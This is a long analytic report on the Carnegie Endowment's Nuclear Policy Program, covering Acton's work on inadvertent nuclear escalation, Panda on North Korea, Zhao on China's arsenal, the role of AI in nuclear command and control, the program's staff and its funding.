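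The debate about these risks had been almost entirely American, although the risks depend heavily on how people in Moscow and Beijing would interpret an attack. Acton recruited Russian and Chinese authors for the 2017 volume. Both teams thought the danger was real and that strategists in their own countries underrated it. The Russians blamed a deep-rooted belief that escalation is always deliberate. The Chinese team reported that most experts in China trust their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and that some suspect Americans of raising the subject to discredit China's military modernization. The Chinese team also thought the risks were somewhat smaller than many foreigners believe.

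### Three ways to escalate

In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (*International Security*, 2018), Acton concentrated on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment that is in space or far from the likely battlefield. He described three escalation mechanisms, two of them new.

The familiar mechanism is crisis instability, the pressure on a government to use its nuclear weapons, or threaten to, before it loses them. Suppose American forces bomb a Russian radar because it helps Russia track American satellites. The radar also watches for incoming nuclear missiles, so Moscow might think the United States has begun a campaign to disarm Russia. It might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington might see that as preparation for a nuclear attack. Acton applies this mechanism mainly to strikes on Russia and China, because the United States has little reason, for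 now, to fear that either could disarm it.

Misinterpreted warning is a danger when Russia or China attacks American systems, a case that Acton says analysts had neglected since the Cold War. Washington might mistake a conventional attack on its satellites or radars for preparation for a nuclear strike, even if American leaders were confident that their own weapons would survive one.

The damage-limitation window could create pressure even if they did not believe that. The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons and intercepting those that get through. This requires working sensors, especially to find mobile missiles. If China began destroying those sensors during a conventional war, Washington might worry that it would lose its chance to limit the damage before the war turned nuclear, which would give it a reason to act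 early.

Some readers could take this argument to mean that the United States can disarm Russia or China, and Acton later added a preface to say that he believes the opposite. He wrote that damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not fully understand this and might not want to give up the option. The mechanism therefore depends on officials overestimating what their own forces can do, which is plausible during a war but hard to test in advance.

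### An attack on an early-warning satellite

Acton's main example is a war between Russia and NATO. American early-warning satellites look for missile launches. They would give the first warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, and they also alert the defenses that shoot down conventional missiles. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, describes how an attack on them could lead to escalation:

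1. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe. American defenses, with help from the satellites, intercept many of them.
2. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its missiles will get through. It has no nuclear purpose.
3. The United States loses some of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming. It knows who attacked the satellites but has to guess why.
4. Washington may conclude that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike on American territory and wants to prevent missile defenses from stopping it. This would be misinterpreted warning. If Washington does not conclude this, it may still worry about the damage-limitation window.
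5. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continue, or bombs anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia to protect its remaining satellites.

Acton considers either response in the last step more likely than immediate nuclear use, though the Pentagon explicitly threatened in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to consider a nuclear response to such attacks. Strikes deep inside Russia would be especially dangerous if the United States had avoided them until then. Moscow could fear for its nuclear forces, and crisis instability would add to the pressure.

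Russia might never take the second step. Acton thinks it would have strong incentives to do so, but the Russian contributors to the 2017 volume expected early-warning satellites to survive a non-nuclear war untouched, although they could not be certain. Zhao and Li wrote in the same volume that some Chinese experts have recommended this kind of attack, but that Americans probably overestimate how likely China is to use anti-satellite weapons.

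### Mistaking one weapon for another

In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) examined what happens when one side is wrong, before launch, about whether a missile or aircraft is nuclear-armed. He considered this more dangerous than confusion about a missile in flight, partly because the mistake can last much longer, giving a government time to act on it. It can also affect any nuclear-armed state, whereas only Russia and the United States could launch a nuclear response before an incoming weapon explodes.

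Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton on the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. If China deployed it with conventional warheads and American intelligence thought they were nuclear, Washington would wrongly believe China had greatly escalated. If American intelligence made the opposite mistake, American forces might bomb missiles they believed were conventional and destroy part of China's nuclear force.

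Such errors have been common. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty coastal-defense cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. The CIA thought they were conventional, so American invasion planners seriously underestimated the island's defenses. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which contributed to an American nuclear alert. In 2017 North Korea described flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear drills, although those aircraft can no longer carry nuclear weapons. None of these mistakes led to nuclear use, so they are little help in estimating how often such a mistake would.

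### What Acton would do about it

Acton does not expect governments to separate their nuclear and conventional forces completely. Doing so would be expensive, and China has discovered that mixing them may discourage American attacks on its conventional forces. He also thinks relations among the three powers are too poor for much cooperation, so he mostly recommends steps that each could take alone.

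The simplest remedy is to make leaders aware of the problem. A president who knows that an attack on a satellite may have a conventional purpose is less likely to overreact to it. Acton wrote in 2018 that no single Pentagon office was responsible for the issue, and he proposed making one senior official, probably the undersecretary of defense for policy, responsible for considering escalation in purchases, war plans and crises. The United States could also reserve some satellites for nuclear missions or replace a few very capable ones with many simpler ones, but he sees drawbacks in both. In Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Acton and his colleague Ankit Panda wrote that Congress had used the fiscal 2020 defense act to ask the undersecretary for a report on the subject.

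In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) suggests that, if relations improve, governments ban anti-satellite weapon tests above a certain altitude, since the most important warning and communication satellites are in high orbits. He also suggests counting long-range gliders under a US-Russian arms treaty and adopting a norm against cyber interference with command systems. To reduce confusion about warheads, he would have each government declare which types of missile and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and would ban new intercontinental missiles whose warhead type is unclear.

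NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so in a war it might have to strike deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. Stationing more troops in the Baltics would reduce that need, but Russia would consider it a provocation.

### How likely is any of this?

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, concluded in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2021) that the risk of a major war between China and the United States inadvertently turning nuclear is "extremely low." He tested three mechanisms against what he knew of China's nuclear forces and their command, control and communications: pressure to use weapons before losing them, an accidental or unauthorized launch, and damage limitation. He had been more worried in an earlier talk, which the Belfer Center summarizes on its page *Sino-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*. In it he named the vulnerability of China's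 forces, the mixing of its missiles and the fog of war as causes of escalation.

Wu and Acton disagree less about policy than about the size of the risk. Wu's finding depends on both sides taking precautions and showing restraint, which Acton also asks for. But Acton thinks low estimates are dangerous, because leaders who consider inadvertent escalation improbable will do less to prevent it and will assume the worst about ambiguous events. He offers no probability of his own and doubts that anyone can calculate one. His argument also covers Russia, and misinterpreted warning is not among the three mechanisms Wu tested.

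Kroenig and Massa (2021) go further in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other options, and that Acton and others rarely explain why anyone would choose nuclear war. They recommend that the United States keep targeting its adversaries' dual-use systems. Their logical point is a good objection to the simplest version of crisis instability, but a weaker one to Acton's account, in which threats, alerts and further conventional strikes usually come before any nuclear use.

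They also point out that no dual-use system has ever caused nuclear escalation, citing the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War, and India and Pakistan. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and the United States has never fought a major conventional war against a nuclear-armed Russia or China. The historical record therefore cannot rule out a danger that would appear mainly in such a war.

A recent forecast gives a rough idea of the risk. In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2026) report that experts put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 percent, rising to 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region. The forecast includes deliberate use, so the inadvertent risk should be lower. It also allows for the possibility that no war happens, whereas Wu's estimate assumes a war. If the chance of a war were one in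 ten, for example, a 1.3 percent chance of a nuclear exchange would mean that about one such war in eight turned nuclear, which few people would call extremely low.

### Dalton, South Asia and the next nuclear states

Dalton's best-known book, *Not War, Not Peace?* (2016), also concerns countries that already have nuclear weapons. Written with Perkovich, it examines how India could get Pakistan to stop terrorist groups from attacking across the border. They compare military options, including army incursions, air strikes and covert operations, with nonviolent pressure, which they favor because a military response could escalate. Pakistan has developed short-range nuclear weapons to deter an Indian invasion. Much of the danger in South Asia is therefore of deliberate first use, which better separation of nuclear and conventional forces would not prevent.

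The program has continued its work on civilian nuclear power, publishing a paper on deploying nuclear energy in October 2025. A month earlier, the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security, a bipartisan group of former officials and scholars, published a long report on proliferation, *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025). The Endowment organized the task force with Harvard's Belfer Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Cuéllar, then the Endowment's president, was one of the task force's three chairs. Dalton and Jane Darby Menton, a fellow in the program, were two of the four people who drafted most of the report.

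The Task Force unanimously concluded that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any state, "friend or foe." This matters more than it used to because, apart from Iran, the countries most likely to seek the bomb soon are American allies and partners. They face growing threats and are less sure that the United States would defend them. Its first recommendation was therefore to strengthen the American commitment to allies and give their conventional forces a larger role. It also urged the United States to:

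- work with China and Russia on proliferation where their interests still overlap
- keep its moratorium on nuclear testing and pursue reductions in nuclear weapons
- export more reactors, so that buyers depend less on Russia and China
- rebuild the government's own expertise and tools for preventing proliferation

The recommendation on testing and reductions is close to the bargain in *Universal Compliance*, which Task Force member Mathews co-wrote. The emphasis on allies is different because it treats deterrence as a way to achieve nonproliferation, which makes it harder to tell which of the two the program is working on. The plan also relies on allies believing American promises, which the Task Force acknowledged the Trump administration had given them reasons to doubt.

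### Has the agenda moved?

The program has described itself publicly for nearly three decades. The first description below comes from the note in Zhang's book, the next two from the announcements that Acton and Dalton had joined, and the last two from the Carnegie Endowment's program page as it appeared in December 2025 and as it appears now.

| Date | Name | Stated purpose or subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
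| Late 1990s | Non-Proliferation Project | Curbing the spread of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2008 | Nonproliferation Program | Curbing the "spread and use" of nuclear weapons |
| 2011 | Nuclear Policy Program | Nuclear industry, nonproliferation, security, disarmament |
| December 2025 | Nuclear Policy Program | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through work on deterrence, disarmament, arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear energy |
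| November 2026 | Nuclear Policy Program | Reducing the risk of nuclear catastrophe through work on deterrence and international security, arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear energy |

All five descriptions cover nonproliferation, at least in substance. Only the two latest include deterrence and arms control, which fits the usual account, but overall the agenda described expanded more than it shifted. It also narrowed in one respect, since chemical and biological weapons were no longer mentioned by 2008.

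The 2008 description also left out disarmament, even though it appeared in the announcement that welcomed Acton as an expert on the subject, so little can be concluded from its absence now. The December 2025 wording was still on the Endowment's website in June 2026, so the change is only a few months old, and the conference notice on the current program page still lists disarmament. Someone may have decided to give the goal less prominence, or may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

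The list of five projects has similar limits. The projects on entanglement and the future of arms control are mainly about armed rivals, while the one on responsible nuclear energy continues the program's work on reactors. Scholars in the program study the use of AI in NC3, but no project has AI in its name, so the list can miss active research. It also doesn't show each project's size. Budgets and staff time would reflect the program's priorities much better than the wording of its website.

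## Ankit Panda, Tong Zhao and the other scholars

Ankit Panda and Tong Zhao both write mainly about countries that already have nuclear weapons. Panda argues that the United States will have to live with North Korea's arsenal, and Zhao tries to explain why China is enlarging its own.

### Panda on North Korea

Panda is the program's Stanton Senior Fellow. On his website, he lists his subjects as nuclear strategy, escalation, nonproliferation, extended deterrence (the American promise to protect allies) and the risks of new technologies, including AI. In *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (2020), he traced how Kim acquired missiles that could reach the American mainland, and argued that Kim wants them above all to keep his government in power.

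Panda's *The New Nuclear Age* (2025) covers the whole world. Its central claim is that the relative safety of the years after the Cold War is over. In *Ankit Panda*, a 2026 interview, the hosts of Frontlines & Backrooms summarize his view that the new era has more nuclear players, fewer restraints and "a dangerous new confidence that escalation can be controlled."

Panda made his fullest case on North Korea in *Pursuing Stable Coexistence*, a paper he wrote for the program with his colleague Frank Aum (Aum and Panda 2025). They propose that Washington treat denuclearization as a distant aspiration and try first to make war less likely, while continuing to deter an attack. North Korea may have enough material for ninety nuclear weapons, and its doctrine allows it to use them preemptively. Because its conventional forces are much weaker than those of the United States and South Korea, it might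 turn to nuclear weapons early in a war it was losing.

They argue that pressure has backfired. In 2005 the United States sanctioned a bank in Macau, freezing $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea left the disarmament talks for a year and conducted its first nuclear test. During another pressure campaign, from 2012 to 2017, it carried out four nuclear tests and nearly a hundred missile tests. Between 1994 and 2002, when the two governments were talking regularly, it tested one ballistic missile and extracted no plutonium.

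This record fits their argument but doesn't prove that talking caused the restraint, since North Korea may test less when it has already decided to bargain. The quiet years also ended badly, with the United States accusing North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which a count of missile tests would miss. Aum and Panda's case is stronger against the present policy, which hasn't produced disarmament or, since October 2019, any official talks.

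Another worry is that tolerating North Korea's weapons would encourage South Korea to build its own. Aum and Panda answer that the current policy already encourages this, because the North's arsenal keeps growing. The Toda Peace Institute's *From Complete Denuclearization of North Korea to Managing Nuclear Risk* describes a growing number of American experts who similarly want to manage the danger first, and mentions Siegfried Hecker's older proposal to halt the program, then shrink it, then eliminate it.

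Panda returned to the argument in August 2026 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is independent of the Endowment. President Trump had just ordered a large cut in military exercises with South Korea, citing his good relationship with Kim and complaining that Seoul had refused to help in the American war against Iran. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US must address drill cuts for 'productive' engagement with Kim* (2026), Panda called the resulting dispute an "unnecessary crisis" that made a joint approach to Kim harder. He also pointed out that the United States had recently used force to remove leaders in Iran and Venezuela, which gave Kim more reason to keep his weapons. Panda thought Washington could still hope privately for denuclearization, but that achieving it would require transforming the whole region's security.

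### What a larger American arsenal would achieve

In July 2026 Acton and Panda examined the American arsenal in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026). They wrote it for a series run by the Endowment's American Statecraft Program, although the Endowment's website also lists it under the Nuclear Policy Program.

They describe two schools of thought. Members of the first believe that damage limitation could let the United States in some sense win a nuclear war. They want more warheads because China is building more targets. Planners generally assume that destroying a missile silo takes two warheads, so the roughly 320 silos China has built since 2020 would require about 640, more than a third of the 1,800 or so the United States deploys. Members of the second school think extra American warheads are useless because enough Russian or Chinese weapons would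 survive any attack to cause a catastrophe.

Acton and Panda decline to settle the debate because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for over eighty years, which leaves little evidence, but they are not neutral. Acton has defended the second view elsewhere, and much of the paper is about why a buildup would fail even if the first were right. Russia would match it, partly because it considers equality with the United States politically important, and China might raise its own requirements. American planners would then have more targets and need still more warheads.

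The United States is also badly placed for a long race. It aims to make eighty plutonium cores a year, but Los Alamos, the only laboratory now producing them, has made fewer than ten a year recently. The current modernization will cost $946 billion through 2034 and yield a force of about the same size. These limits would take time to matter, because the United States has nearly 2,000 warheads in storage and could load some of them onto existing missiles.

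Acton and Panda reject the argument, made by many supporters of a buildup, that it would reassure allies. They say allies who doubt American promises worry about whether the president would be willing to fight for them, which more warheads would not change. They also think nuclear weapons bring little political influence, except to weak countries. North Korea used its program to keep the United States negotiating on and off for over twenty years and got limited aid in return. They argue that China's influence today comes from its economy, diplomacy and conventional forces. According to Zhao, China's leader expects more political influence from his nuclear weapons than Acton and Panda think they bring.

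### Zhao on China's buildup

Zhao studied physics and international relations at Tsinghua University, worked in the Beijing city government's foreign affairs office and earned a doctorate at Georgia Tech. The Cipher Brief describes him as a fellow of the program at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, the Endowment's former center in Beijing. He was still working in Beijing in February 2022, according to NSI's *Tong Zhao Biography* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao* page now lists him as a Washington-based senior fellow of both the program and Carnegie China, the Endowment's East Asia-based center on contemporary China.

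Zhao's joint post lets him cover a wide range of subjects, including civilian reactors. In *Can China Turn Its Small Modular Reactor Ambitions into Commercial Reality?*, written for Carnegie China in October 2026, he discusses Linglong One, a 125-megawatt plant in Hainan that may become the first commercial small modular reactor on land. He argues that selling such reactors will be harder than building them.

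His main subject is China's arsenal. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it now has approximately 600. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Analysts usually explain the increase either as a defense against improving American weapons or as preparation for a more aggressive foreign policy. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, thinks both explanations miss the politics inside China. He gives four reasons to doubt that American military technology is the main cause:

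- American capabilities improved gradually, while China's buildup was sudden. China did not expand much after Ronald Reagan announced his missile defense program in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defenses in 2002.
- Hundreds of silos are an expensive way to beat missile defenses. Decoys or maneuvering missiles would be cheaper, and Russia chose to develop new kinds of delivery system.
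- Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the existing force was largely adequate.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. If the United States had provoked the buildup, Beijing had every reason to say so.

Zhao argues instead that President Xi Jinping sees a large arsenal as a way to change how the United States treats China. In Zhao's account, Xi expected American hostility to increase as China became stronger, and believed that visible strategic power would persuade Washington to accept China's rise and its political system. Soon after taking office in 2012, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful," a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in 2015. In March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, he ordered the military to "accelerate" its work on strategic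 deterrence.

In Zhao's account, Xi helped create the threat he feared. His assertive policies alarmed Western governments, and their reaction convinced him that he had been right to prepare. He also gave the military more freedom and listened less to the civilian experts who had defended a small arsenal. Zhao therefore expects Chinese nuclear policy to become less coherent, and doubts that technical talks can succeed while political relations are so poor.

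Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, offers a rival explanation in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). He argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders consider the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building and stopped producing bomb material, although it could barely have retaliated against the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary. They concluded that American missile defenses and precision weapons could defeat China's small force, and they decided how large a new one would be during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

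This is a good answer to Zhao's first point. China had little reason to respond to Reagan's missile defenses when the United States was almost an ally, and by Zhang's dating the United States was not yet China's main adversary in 2002 either. Zhao's second point is also incomplete, as he partly acknowledges. Silos may be a poor response to missile defense, but having many of them makes a disarming first strike much harder. Zhang's theory has more trouble explaining the experts' surprise and the official denials, though governments often hide military programs they consider defensive.

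The two scholars agree on a good deal, including the importance of Xi's early years and of his view of the United States. They disagree about what the new warheads are for, and neither has access to the records that could settle it. If Zhang is right, American restraint on missile defense and counterforce weapons could limit the buildup, but if Zhao is right, such restraint would help less unless political relations also improved. Restraint is unlikely to be tested soon, because Trump plans a much larger missile defense, the Golden Dome.

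Zhao has since given more attention to misunderstanding on both sides. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026), a program paper, he says each government sees its own strategy as a response to the other's. Chinese analysts consider a state aggressive if it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or try to win a nuclear war, and they think the United States would do both. American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear use if it starts losing a conventional war, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement soon, so he recommends steps such as clearer signals and more openness about each side's intentions.

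### AI and the decision to launch

AI could affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by authorizing a launch in place of a human, or by shaping the warnings and advice that a human relies on. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the first danger. It is a political commitment without inspections, and it puts no specific limits on AI that analyzes radar data, looks for enemy missiles or drafts options for a president.

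A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Letting a machine order the launch could make the threat more credible, though few people want that. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz discuss this argument in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026), an episode of the podcast Panda hosts for the website *War on the Rocks*. The obvious drawback is that nobody could call off the attack if the machine made a mistake.

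AI that only gives warning or advice is more likely, and some of it is already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting of more than sixty specialists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, paid for the meeting. The specialists noted that militaries already use AI in some components of NC3. They worried most about AI that supports decisions and less about uses such as maintenance. Some feared that faster analysis would leave leaders less time to talk to the other side. A president could keep full legal control of a launch and still make a terrible decision because software had mistaken something harmless for an attack.

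Panda wrote one of the two background papers for that meeting. Most of it is about what the nuclear age can teach people who want to regulate AI, and he is careful about the comparison. Inspectors can define how much plutonium a country needs for a bomb, but nobody can say as precisely how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous. His one direct recommendation for NC3 is about the United States' reliability screening for people who work with nuclear weapons. He would extend it to deal with AI, since some people's behavior has changed after long interactions with it. This is sensible, but it leaves out most of what could go wrong with the software itself.

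Outside the program, Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. But better sensors on one side can frighten the other. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a *New York Times* review of over a hundred Chinese studies in which military researchers expressed fear that American AI could locate China's missiles. Acton and Panda mention the reverse possibility, that Chinese AI might help find American submarines. Either development could weaken a government's confidence that its forces would survive an attack, even if humans made every decision.

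An AI system outside the nuclear forces might also cause a crisis. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that such a system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government minutes to work out whether its rival had attacked. This resembles the entanglement problem that Acton studies, with the added difficulty that the rival government might not know what its own software had done.

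The program itself has published less on AI than its scholars' activity suggests. Panda's background paper, podcasts and newsletter all appeared elsewhere.

### The staff

The Carnegie Endowment listed 21 people on the program's staff in late November 2026. Nine are nonresident scholars, whose main jobs are elsewhere. Several of the other twelve, including Hinderstein and Sinan Ülgen, a former Turkish diplomat at Carnegie Europe, divide their time or formally belong to another part of the Endowment.

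Jamie Kwong, a fellow, studies the effects of climate change on nuclear forces. Jane Darby Menton, also a fellow, works on proliferation. Ariel Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, is a senior fellow in both this program and the technology program. The Endowment also lists a visiting scholar, John Pendleton, and a junior Stanton Fellow, Benjamin Harris.

The nonresident scholars provide much of the program's expertise on reactors. Christopher Hanson chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under Biden, and Trump dismissed him from the commission in June 2025. Daniela Lulache ran Romania's nuclear power company, and Mark Hibbs covered the industry for many years as a journalist. Other nonresidents specialize in strategy. Fiona Cunningham studies China's military, Lauren Sukin studies alliances and public opinion, and Lindsay Rand works on new technologies.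 Nicole Grajewski, an expert on Iran and Russia, was a resident fellow until she took a university post in Paris. Fumihiko Yoshida, Perkovich's co-author in 2025, is also a nonresident.

### In and out of government

Rose Gottemoeller, now a nonresident senior fellow, directed the Endowment's Moscow center from 2006 to 2008. She then joined the Obama administration and led the American team that negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty limiting the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. She was later deputy secretary general of NATO.

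New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American concern that the treaty left too few weapons to deal with China as well as Russia. Acton and Panda wrote in July that neither the United States nor Russia was known to have exceeded the old limits, but doubted this would last. They recalled a joke among arms controllers that some of the treaty's biggest fans were American nuclear targeters, because it gave them a fixed number of targets that inspectors regularly visited.

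Pranay Vaddi went from the State Department to a fellowship in the program, where he and Acton wrote about new forms of arms control. He then returned to government and became the senior official for arms control on Biden's National Security Council staff. He is no longer on the program's list. Acton and Panda cite an essay he wrote with Vipin Narang, another former official, as an example of the view that the United States needs more nuclear weapons.

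### Who pays

Several job titles suggest who funds the post. Panda and Harris hold posts named for the Stanton Foundation, which the broadcasting executive Frank Stanton created and which supports nuclear security fellowships at several institutions. Zhao held one of these fellowships at Harvard earlier in his career. The Japanese government supports Perkovich's chair. Acton's chair is named for Jessica Mathews, the Endowment's former president, but the title does not identify the donors.

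The Carnegie Corporation of New York remains important to the Nuclear Policy Program. According to the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Dr. James M. Acton*, Acton won a competitive grant from the Corporation's program on "New Technologies and the Nuclear Threat" for his research on escalation. Such grants may be one reason for the Nuclear Policy Program's growing interest in technology, since foundations can encourage work on a subject by funding it. But Acton was writing about hypersonic weapons by 2013, so the grant may have supported an interest he already had.

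In April 2025 the Corporation's president, Louise Richardson, announced a new fund for nuclear research, particularly on reducing risk and on how nuclear weapons interact with space and AI. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reports that the Corporation, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge would distribute $10.2 million over two years. Grants would probably be at least $500,000, so there would be about twenty at most. Think tanks could apply, but the article appeared before the donors had chosen recipients, and it is not clear whether the program received any of the money.

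Donors can affect research by choosing which questions to fund, as well as by influencing a scholar's conclusions, which is the more common concern. Japan, one of Perkovich's donors, advocates disarmament while relying on American nuclear weapons for protection. His 2025 study puts managed rivalry ahead of abolition for now, a position such a government can easily accept. There is no evidence that Japan shaped the study, and its emphasis on politics goes back to his 2008 work with Acton.

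The Endowment cites its rule against taking institutional positions as a safeguard. The rule leaves Acton and Zhao free to disagree with their colleagues in print, but it does not cover what a donor may ask for or how the Endowment would respond. A list of the program's grants, with their amounts and conditions, would be more useful for judging its independence.
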